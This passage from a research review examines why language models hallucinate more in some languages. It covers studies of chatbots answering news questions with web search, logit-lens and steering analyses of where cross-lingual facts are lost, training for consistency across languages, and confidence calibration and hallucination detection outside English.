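In the 30-language study, the questions also covered different subjects in each language, because GPT-4 wrote them from that language's own Wikipedia. The researchers used only articles of at least 2,000 characters that had gone through a certain amount of editing. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that meet these conditions may be mostly about well-known subjects, which would make the questions easier. The biographies covered the same 485 people in every language, so differences in subject can't explain the gap there. But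 most of those people are American or speak English, which probably gives English an advantage.

Both results could therefore be right. There is fairly good evidence that when models write about the same internationally famous people in different languages, a larger share of their statements are false in lower-resource languages. It is unclear whether this also holds for subjects that each language's own Wikipedia covers. A model may state some local facts correctly only in the local language, and a test built around American celebrities would miss them.

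### Model size and the number of supported languages

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report that models supporting more languages hallucinate more. They cite EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages, and Gemma 2, which had the lowest rates and, according to Google, supports only English. The correlation across models was 0.88 (p = 0.049). For a correlation of that size, this p-value implies only five data points, so a single unusual model family could have produced the result. The families also differ in training data and many other ways.

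On the biographies, by contrast, Qwen2 and Aya 23, which had extensive multilingual training, did better in the languages they support than Llama 3, which Meta had not optimised for multilingual use. Adding languages may still harm very small models. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that the gap between models with up to 3 billion parameters and those with 7 to 9 billion was wider among models that support many languages.

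Larger models generally hallucinated less in all three studies, but the larger Gemma 2 model hallucinated slightly more than the smaller one, and Qwen3-14B did better in German than models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Even among models with around 70 billion parameters, Chataigner and colleagues found more hallucination in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

### Conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin

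In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on everyday conversations. They had GPT-3.5 translate two English collections into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and checked the translations by hand. They conclude that models hallucinate very little in Mandarin and much more in Hindi and Farsi.

Das and colleagues describe Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin as low-resource, but Mandarin is not. Chinese makes up 4.17% of Common Crawl, compared with 0.67% for Persian (Farsi) and 0.18% for Hindi, according to the figures Chataigner and colleagues used to sort their languages. Das and colleagues attribute the good Mandarin results to the large amount of training data. Read this way, their finding would support the view that models hallucinate more in languages with less data.

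The evidence is weak, however. One measure, a program that checks factual consistency, gave every model about 90% or higher in every language, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Another estimates whether a reply follows from a reference text, and its results vary widely. On one collection, GPT-4o scored 94% in Mandarin, 8% in Hindi and 6% in Farsi. On the same collection, GPT-3.5 scored 27% in Mandarin, 55% in Hindi and 30% in Farsi, which contradicts the claim that Mandarin was consistently better.

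Many of the published examples are also not hallucinations in the sense of false or unsupported statements. When one speaker asked in Hindi how old the other's children were, GPT-3.5 replied that it would be happy to help answer the question, which is useless but not false. Small talk often has no correct answer, and without a detailed human evaluation we can't tell how many of the low scores came from falsehoods.

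### Chatbots that search the web

None of these models could look anything up. Commercial chatbots often can, and a search could in principle supply facts that a model never learned. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with their own search tools switched on. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles in each of six BBC news services, 2,100 in total. Local journalists write these articles in their own languages rather than translating them from English. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in the city of Kanpur.

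The table shows the percentage of correct answers. With five options per question, guessing would give 20%.

| Chatbot | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
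| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, lowers all the averages, but the gap remains without it. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary that two of the researchers wrote for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts the other five chatbots' error rate at about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% in the other languages.

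The amount of text in a language doesn't predict these results well. French makes up 4.64% of Common Crawl and Arabic 0.59%, yet average accuracy was almost the same in both. Hindi has less text than either, so a shortage may matter only below some level, but one language isn't enough to establish that.

### Why search is the likelier cause

When Suzgun and colleagues switched off the search tools, the chatbots' accuracy was between 51% and 61% in English and near 60% in Hindi. If the chatbots had trouble understanding Hindi, they should have done worse in Hindi without search too. They could answer that many questions about new events because they already knew something about the people and places involved, or could guess from the options. Switching search on raised GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. This suggests that Hindi users benefited much less from search,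 though the comparison is imperfect because the English and Hindi questions were different.

The errors also suggest a search problem. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right subject that gave different details from the original article. In only 3.3% had it found the right source and misread it. All three models assigned the same cause to just over half of the errors, so the percentages are approximate.

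These shares cover all six languages. Diverging sources caused 38.5% of the errors in Hindi and 39.5% in French, so this kind of error is not specific to Hindi. It was more frequent there because the chatbots made nearly twice as many errors overall in Hindi as in French.

One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors is Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found a figure of 10% to 12% on an English-language industry website and answered 10%. Suzgun and colleagues don't consider this a hallucination in the usual sense, because the chatbot accurately reported what it had found. Both figures may be defensible, since the sources covered different periods and defined the group differently, but the answer was still wrong for someone who wanted the figure in the news that day.

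The chatbots' citations fit this explanation. Grok 4 cited BBC News about eight or nine times a day in each of the other five languages but only 2.1 times a day in Hindi. The English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the six chatbots' citations for Hindi questions, but that was still more than the 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. The English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sites for Russian and Turkish questions, where accuracy was around 90%, so reliance on English sources alone can't explain why accuracy was so much lower in Hindi.

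Even if the errors come from search, the language model may be partly responsible, because it writes the search query and chooses which results to use, and it may do both worse in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues list several other possible causes. The events may have more coverage in English, the search engines may rank English pages higher, or training on mostly English text may lead the models to prefer English sources. They can't separate these causes without access to the companies' search systems.

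### How far the news results apply

The Hindi gap might be smaller for people in India. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location, so the chatbots may have received more English pages than they would have in India. The BBC's Hindi service also publishes more local, transport and education news, topics on which the chatbots did worse in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

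All the questions came from articles by the BBC, which tries to stop AI companies from collecting its work without permission. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC. A chatbot could answer correctly without citing it, but a chatbot that couldn't read the original article had to find the same detail elsewhere. This is probably harder for a local story that only a few Hindi outlets covered, so questions based on other publishers' articles could produce a different gap.

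The multiple-choice format may hide problems in languages other than English. In April 2026 the researchers repeated the test for one day with and without answer options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% without them. GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic fell by 32 percentage points, about twice its average drop across languages. That result comes from only 25 questions, but it suggests that GPT-5's Arabic score in the main test, which was nearly as high as its English score, may have depended heavily on the right answer being among the options.

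## Why does a model know a fact in one language and get it wrong in another?

When a model gets a fact wrong, asking the same question in several languages can help show whether it never learned the fact, which an overall error rate can't show. Researchers call differing answers across languages cross-lingual factual inconsistency. For example, when asked for Canada's capital, Llama 2 answered Ottawa in English and Toronto in Chinese.

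A right answer in one language is strong evidence that the model learned the fact, though it may have guessed. It doesn't show what went wrong in the other language. The model may not have recognised a name in the question, may not have found the fact when asked in that language, or may have found it and then written the wrong word.

### Facts known in Arabic and missed in English

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) tested 14 open models on questions whose answer is always a country. Several models correctly answered in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but got this wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili. A question about the city of Dharan got the right answer, Nepal, in Nepali and a wrong one in English. So models don't always answer most accurately in English.

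The paper describes its benchmark as 10,000 facts, but these are about 800 questions, each in 13 languages. Every language is paired with one country, such as Swahili with Kenya. The table shows error rates for some of the models:

| Model | Questions in the country's own language (%) | Questions in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.2 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6 | 25.8 |
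| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.7 | 66.0 |

The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the gap. Guessing might explain some of it. A model that answered "Nepal" to every question in Nepali would get all the Nepali questions about Nepal right without knowing anything. Models do rely on such associations. When Aggarwal and colleagues told Mistral 7B that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey in China, and asked who lives in Russia, it answered that neither did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. Llama 3 70B can't have relied mainly on such guesses, since it also got 90% of the questions right in other languages. For the smaller models, the gap probably overstates how many facts they knew only in the local language.

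The researchers also calculate a transfer score from the two error rates, a and b, written as fractions:

transfer = 2 × (1 / (|a − b| + 1) − 1/2)

The error rates are more informative than this score, which depends only on the difference between them. A model that gets everything wrong receives a perfect 1, and Gemma 2 2B scores lower than Phi-3.5 4B (0.473 against 0.563) even though it made far fewer errors in both columns.

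Models sometimes get a fact wrong because they misread a name in the question. Llama 3 70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it misread the name as "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil. A model is less likely to make this mistake in languages that spell names as English does. Models did better in Swahili and Turkish than in most other languages with little training data, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to the two languages' use of the Latin alphabet. If a name looks the same in Swahili and English, a model can reuse what it learned about the English word. High scores in such languages may therefore be weak evidence that facts carry over when the spelling changes.

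### Following an answer through the layers

To find out where an answer goes wrong, researchers use the logit lens to read a model's middle layers as words. It converts the hidden state after layer ℓ into probabilities for the next token:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, norm rescales it as the model would before its last step, and W contains the vector of every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers can then track the right answer's rank from layer to layer.

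Wang and colleagues built a dataset called KLAR for this purpose. It contains 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as a country's capital or a person's field of work. Every prompt ends with "The answer is:", so the model's next words should be the answer. They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a very small version of BLOOM, in seven.

They also compared hidden states between languages. For example, an English question about Canada's capital could be paired with a Spanish question about Canada's capital, Spain's capital or Spain's official language. In the early layers of Llama 2, the hidden states were similar for all such pairs, largely because the prompts ended with the same token, a colon. (Chinese and Japanese prompts use a different colon, so they were less similar to English ones in these layers.) Around layer 9 of 32, pairs about different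 relations, such as capital and official language, became less similar, which suggests that the model was identifying the kind of fact requested. From layer 12, pairs about different countries also became less similar, as the model began to extract the answer. Hidden states for the same question in two languages stayed similar until about layer 28, when the language transition began.

The lens showed a matching pattern. From about layer 12, the right answer rose in the ranking in both English and the question's language. From layer 28, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. When Llama 2's final answer was wrong, the middle layers looked much the same, but a wrong word overtook the right one during the transition to the question's language. Llama 2's change from "Ottawa" in the middle layers to "Toronto" in its Chinese answer follows this pattern, though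 the layer numbers are averages over many facts and may differ for that question.

Most of the words in Llama 2's middle layers were English, whatever the language of the question. BLOOM's were a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages that use the Latin alphabet. Wang and colleagues therefore describe a shared space of concepts biased towards the languages most common in a model's training data, rather than a hidden translation into English.

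### Bypassing the last layers

If the last layers introduce errors, bypassing them should help. Wang and colleagues replaced the last steps of the calculation with a simple linear formula:

final hidden state ≈ A · h + b

For each language, they estimated A and b from facts the model already answered correctly, 25 per relation. In Llama 2, the formula started from the hidden state at layer 30. The table compares average accuracy, in percent, with that of other methods:

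| Method | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 25 facts per relation | 72.3 | 31.7 |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| Translating the word the lens finds | 13.9 | 15.7 |

With the shortcut, Llama 2 correctly wrote "Ottawa" in Chinese. But the shortcut removed only about one in six of the model's errors, so the last few layers may not cause most of them.

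The bottom row of the table doesn't fit the theory well. If the middle layers contain the right answer in English, translating it should work well, but it almost always failed. Wang and colleagues blame the translation software. A more likely reason is that they read the answer from the same layer where the shortcut starts. In Llama 2, this is two layers after the transition begins, when the English word is already falling in the ranking. The lens also shows tokens, which may be only part of a name. Reading whole answers from a layer before the transition would be a fairer test.

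### Answers that never form

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a second point at which a model can lose the right answer. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered 21.3% of the multilingual prompts correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right answer ranked first in English around layer 21, but the model failed to translate it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first.

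This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who identify the language transition as the main point of failure, but they looked at facts the model got right in English. Lu and colleagues sorted all the wrong answers, presumably including those about facts the model didn't know in any language. Their 78.3% therefore includes both missing knowledge and knowledge the model failed to use.

To recover the answers lost in conversion, the researchers first tested whether the model could translate them. When explicitly asked to translate the English answer, it got 56.1% right. Layers 22 to 27 contributed most both to translating and to answering factual questions, but their activity in the two tasks was only partly similar. The researchers averaged the hidden states for translation prompts, subtracted the average for factual prompts, and added the resulting vector at layer 21 whenever the model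 answered a factual question. This raised the share of correct English answers that led to correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%.

For answers that never formed, they used a different vector. They averaged the hidden states for prompts with five worked examples, doubled the result and added it at layer 3. Using both vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

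These gains are good evidence that the model had learned many of the facts it got wrong. The researchers used the same vectors for every question, and a fixed vector can't supply both the currency of one country and the religion of another. But some of the gains may have come from making the task clearer. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is", which a model can continue in many reasonable ways without naming a religion. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which makes the expected kind of answer obvious, worked better than the vectors, and fine-tuning also did better overall.

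### The translation barrier

The last conversion step may also cause problems beyond factual questions. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that models often write poorly in smaller languages because they find the right concept but can't express it in the output language.

They tested this by asking Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate 400 single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, which gave 108 language pairs. When a model's final answer was wrong, they checked whether an earlier layer had contained the right word in any language except the source language. If it had, they attributed the error to the conversion. By this measure, conversion caused more than half of the errors in 65% of the language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama, and it caused an especially large share when the target language was low-resource. With Telugu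 words, Aya usually failed earlier because it didn't understand them.

This method probably overestimates how many errors come from the conversion. It counts a middle layer as correct if the right word appears there in any of 35 languages, and it checks several layers, but the final output has to match in one particular language. Bafna and colleagues also took the list of acceptable words from Google Translate. If the list is less complete for smaller languages, some correct final answers in those languages will have counted as failures.

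The result supports the idea of a late conversion step, because more than 90% of the correct final words had also appeared in another language at an earlier layer. English accounted for only 30.7% of the correct middle-layer words in Aya and 48.5% in Llama, and most of the rest were in other high-resource languages. But translating a word is easier than recalling a fact, because the prompt already contains the concept. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often models fail to find a fact at all.

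### Do newer models have a shared space?

Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M are small, old models, so the account needs support from newer ones. It also needs support from other methods, because the logit lens applies the model's last step to hidden states before later layers have processed them.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared the ordinary lens with the tuned lens, which Nie and colleagues also used on Llama 3. When the researchers generated short texts from middle layers, the ordinary lens gave more weight to English, while the tuned lens gave more weight to the languages of the task. The tuned lens's trained corrections may shift its reading of a middle layer towards the language of the final answer, so neither lens gives a neutral estimate of how English the middle layers are.

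Activation patching is a stronger test because it changes something inside the model. Researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt into the calculation for another and see whether the output changes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used patching and the lens on the same prompts, and the results mostly agreed. When the target language was Russian, the lens gave Cyrillic letters at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. When the target was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, common English words such as "the" peaked at 47% at layer 22 before falling to 3%. These results suggest that the model settles on English and similar high-resource languages first and switches to the target language late, although the experiment tracked languages rather than facts.

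*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) looked at the first word of the reasoning in three models, Qwen-3, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow and CAT-Thinking looked similar through most layers and differed only in the last few, where Swallow shifted to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages. The paper relies on the lens alone and calls this evidence suggestive rather than causal.

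Only the developer of a closed commercial model can inspect its hidden states. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that Lindsey and colleagues traced calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found components shared between languages working alongside language-specific ones. When languages competed, English often dominated. These findings fit the idea of a shared space biased toward English, but they suggest that the stages are less cleanly separated than in the account of Llama 2.

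*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) offers other evidence, from models that could use English openly. It gave four models a set of tools that included a translator, then took the translator away. Among runs of similar length, the models' behaviour then agreed less across languages, and the drop was larger for models that had translated more. The models kept using English even when told to reason in the language of the task, complying less than 1% of the time. They clearly depended on English for consistency here, but using a translation tool is different from passing through English-like hidden states.

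A fact could also be present in a form that the lens can't read. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) proposes that models represent the truth of a claim in every language, but that the representation in other languages is rotated relative to English. Suppose the model represents two true claims in English as (2, 1) and (2, −1) and two false ones as (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). If it judges a claim true when the first number is positive, it gets all four right. If the Hindi versions are rotated by 90 degrees, the true claims become (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the false ones become (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The first number no longer separates true from false, but the second does. Rotating the Hindi states back would restore the right judgements without teaching the model any facts.

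If real models work this way, some of the answers that never appeared in Lu and colleagues' experiment may still have been present. The logit lens has the same weakness as the model in this example, because it decodes every hidden state as if it came from the last layer.

### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They argue that much of the gap arises because a model's answers vary more when the question is in another language than when it is in the language from which the model learned the fact.

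Suppose a model asked in Chinese for Canada's capital answers Ottawa 45% of the time, Toronto 30% of the time and other cities the rest of the time. A single answer is more likely to be wrong than right, but the most common answer over many attempts will be correct. If the figures for Ottawa and Toronto were swapped, more attempts would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Piratla and colleagues raised scores by up to 12 points by combining several answers in various ways, so variation between answers explains at least part of the gap between languages in some models.

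*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also found significantly more variation between runs in lower-resource languages, and more inconsistency for rarer facts. According to the paper, testing more languages makes a disagreement more likely. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering correctly in each of 13 languages, it would be right in some and wrong in others on about 75% of questions. A high rate of inconsistency therefore doesn't show that the model stores facts separately by language. Researchers also need to know how often the model's answers differ when they repeat the question in the same language.

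A faulty language transition could produce different answers on different attempts. If the transition leaves Ottawa only slightly more likely than Toronto, small changes in wording or random sampling could determine which one the model writes.

### Training models to agree across languages

If a model already has the facts, training might teach it to use them in more languages. For *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built 58,807 multiple-choice questions, each in 12 languages, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They trained OLMo 2 7B, which had learned mostly from English text, and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose earlier training was more multilingual.

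Their own method is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers the same question in all 12 languages and earns 1 point for each correct answer, loses half a point for each answer that isn't among the options, and earns an extra point if all 12 answers are right. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning and two existing methods, DCO and CM-Align. DCO makes a model's preferences among possible answers more alike across languages, and CM-Align uses the model's English answers as the standard for other languages.

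The table shows the effect on KLAR, where the model has to write the answer itself. The first row gives accuracy in percent and the others give changes in percentage points. "New languages" are those that the PolyFact training didn't include.

| Training | OLMo 2, trained languages | OLMo 2, new languages | Qwen 2.5, trained languages | Qwen 2.5, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 13.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
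| Supervised fine-tuning | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

The models improved in new languages, so they learned more than the PolyFact answers. But von Rad and colleagues found that most of the gain from GRPO came from reducing incoherent answers, which has little to do with transferring facts. Before training, OLMo 2 often produced random numbers, the word "what" or mixtures of several languages.

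Even after training, the models rarely answered a question correctly in every language. On PolyFact's own test, OLMo 2 answered 1.7% of the questions correctly in all 12 languages before training and 1.9% after GRPO. Qwen 2.5 with DCO did best, at 11.8%. On Global-MMLU, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen 2.5's accuracy in low-resource languages fell by 2.1 points after GRPO and by 3.2 after CM-Align.

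GRPO also led OLMo 2 to give some correct answers in the wrong language. Before training, the lens showed that the model retrieved "London" for a Spanish question but failed to output "Londres". Training corrected some such errors but introduced nearly as many new ones. The researchers attribute this to Wikidata, which often lists only an English name for a person or company, even in other languages. Training then rewards the English name as the correct Spanish answer, so the model learns to give it.

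The pattern of errors partly supports this. Questions with names as answers make up 55% of KLAR, but they accounted for 73% of the answers that got worse in Spanish and 76% in French. In Russian the share was 61%, not much more than we would expect by chance. The Russian result is also uncertain, because the main text lists only Greek and Hebrew as getting worse overall, while an appendix lists only Russian.

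Names make transfer harder to measure. If the right answer is "Toyota" in both English and French, a model can answer correctly in French without making any language transition. The lens has the same problem, because it can't show whether a middle layer contains the English word or the French one.

Further pretraining both models on talks with parallel versions in several languages didn't help either. This alone lowered KLAR accuracy by 5.0 to 7.5 points for OLMo 2 and 8.8 to 12.0 points for Qwen 2.5. Multiple-choice scores fell much less, and OLMo 2's hardly changed, so the models had probably retained the facts but become worse at producing answers.

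### Steering the answer while the model runs

In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) studied questions that can have more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. A model may give one answer to such a question in English and another in German without being wrong in either. Manev aimed to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

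Manev first asked four models the same questions repeatedly in six languages and measured how far apart the answers were. If P and Q are the shares of each answer in two languages and M is their average, the distance is

√(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two languages have no answers in common. It averaged 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. Questions about capitals had an average distance of 0.13, compared with 0.41 for questions about people's occupations, which often have several good answers.

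The simplest remedy was to tell the model, in English, to take the perspective of someone from the target language's community. In one version of the test, the distance between English and German answers fell from 0.524 to 0.396 with this prompt and to 0.436 with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, much as Lu and colleagues did. For Bulgarian, the distance fell from 0.583 to 0.490 with the prompt and to 0.504 with steering.

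Steering did more damage on ordinary questions, where the answers hadn't needed correcting. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved answers further from the Bulgarian ones for 182 subjects and closer for 36. For Spanish, the figures were 234 and 58. Neither the prompt nor training small add-ons to the model changed the answers to these questions much. These results measure agreement between languages, so an answer could move closer to the Bulgarian one and still be false.

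The prompt's effect also went well beyond factual answers. Gemma was given invented everyday scenarios with one option typical of the target culture and one typical of English-speaking countries. It chose the target culture's option 32.7% of the time without the prompt and 86.0% with it. Steering barely raised the rate, to 33.3%. A model told to answer as a German may well choose whatever seems most stereotypically German, which doesn't help someone who asks in German and wants the right answer.

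## Can anyone tell when an answer in another language is unreliable?

A wrong answer does less harm if something warns the user about it. The model can give a confidence level with each answer, or the software around it can hold back doubtful answers. Both depend on calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and Bengali and states 80% confidence in each answer. If 80 of the English answers and 50 of the Bengali ones are right, the model is well calibrated in English but overconfident by 30 percentage points in Bengali. A Bengali speaker who trusts the stated confidence would expect only 20 of the 50 mistakes.

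Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. In the example, all the answers fall into one bin, so the error is 0% in English and 30% in Bengali.

Confidence can have a low calibration error without helping anyone pick out the wrong answers. If the model's confidence had been 50% for every Bengali answer, its calibration error would have been 0, but right and wrong answers would have had the same confidence. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 100 is perfect, and 50 is no better than guessing.

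### Confidence outside English

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions that people had translated from English into 14 languages. They took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table shows five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Calibration error, English | Calibration error, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
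|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

All eight models were worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones outside English. Calibration error was also larger outside English for every model except Olmo 3, which was already badly calibrated in English. Training on more languages may help, since Qwen3 was trained on text in 119 languages and Qwen2.5 on text in 29.

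Llama 3's lowest calibration error outside English was 8.2%, in Yoruba. But it got only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its AUROC was 58. It was fairly well calibrated in Yoruba because its confidence was low and most of its answers were wrong.

According to Zhou and colleagues, Aya was overconfident in every language, while Llama 3 was underconfident outside English. The Llama 3 result may partly reflect the test's format. If the four options shared all the probability, the most likely one would always have at least 25%. Llama 3 got 38.2% of the Arabic questions right, so its confidence could then be at most about 13 points too low, yet its calibration error in Arabic was 33.1%. Either it was often overconfident, or it assigned much of its probability to tokens other than the four options, such as the first word of a sentence.

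Tuning can also raise a model's confidence in languages missing from the tuning examples. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) used two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. After instruction tuning on high-resource languages, models became much more confident in low-resource ones, but their accuracy there improved little or not at all. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give the right token somewhat less than 100% of the probability, reduced the problem without any examples in the low-resource languages.

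### What happens when software relies on the number

Some systems act on a model's confidence without showing it to anyone. A company might let a cheap model answer when its confidence is above a threshold and pass other requests to a more expensive model or a person. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) questions whether confidence is a reliable signal in every language, because earlier studies had found that it matched accuracy less closely in low-resource languages and in languages very different from English.

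Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, measured what such a threshold does in 14 languages. They tested 25 open models that developers had fine-tuned to return a probability for each option, for example to choose a tool or judge whether a request is harmful. For each model they found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. They then applied that threshold to matching questions in the other languages. The table gives averages over the 25 models, with changes from English in percentage points:

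| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1 |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 |

Confidence fell outside English, but on average only about half as much as accuracy did. In Tamil, the share of wrong answers among accepted answers doubled from 5% to 10%.

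A developer can set a separate threshold for each language. In English, 85% of answers passed the threshold, but to get back to 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models had to abstain more often and answer only 60% of the questions. Setting the thresholds requires questions with known answers in each language. With 50 of them, average accuracy on new questions reached 93.7%, and with 500 it reached 94.9%.

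The models varied widely around these averages. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7. A threshold that works for one model in Tamil may therefore be far too low for another.

The real gaps may be larger than those in the table, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. Du and colleagues gave the models the same questions in human and machine translation, and accuracy was higher on the machine version in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, the gap to English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine one. The models were also less overconfident on the machine-translated questions, so a developer who tests only on those could wrongly conclude that the English threshold is safe.

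### Three kinds of hallucination detector

A detector estimates whether a particular answer is false. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of detector.

One method is a classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. The researchers recorded the last layer's activations as the model produced the first token of each answer. They then trained a small neural network on 80% of the answers, which they had already marked right or wrong, and tested it on the other 20%.

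SelfCheckGPT uses only the text of the model's answers. The researchers asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 1 and once at a temperature of 0, then measured how often the words of the temperature-0 answer appeared in the other 20. Invented answers should vary more than answers based on facts the model has learned.

Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers but groups them by meaning, so "Mertzon" and "The capital is Mertzon" count as the same answer. The detector calculates the entropy over these groups instead of over single tokens. If one answer gets half of the probability and two others get a quarter each, the entropy is about 1.04 with natural logarithms, and the detector treats the answer as doubtful.

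Neither SelfCheckGPT nor semantic entropy can catch an error that the model repeats every time.

### Accuracy falls further than detection

Datta and colleagues tested two Mistral models and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In three tasks, the models had to name the capital, country or official language of a place. The other two tasks, which weren't available in Urdu, used multiple-choice questions in science and the humanities.

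One question asked for the capital of Irion County. Llama 70B correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but it answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali, and it was wrong in Urdu too. The table compares English with Bengali, averaged over the four models:

| Task | Accuracy (%), English | Accuracy (%), Bengali | Classifier AUROC, English | Classifier AUROC, Bengali | SelfCheckGPT AUROC, English | SelfCheckGPT AUROC, Bengali |
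|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 77 | 28 | 79 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| Country | 78 | 28 | 84 | 82 | 76 | 64 |
| Official language | 81 | 31 | 83 | 82 | 65 | 66 |
| Science | 61 | 42 | 80 | 66 | 59 | 54 |
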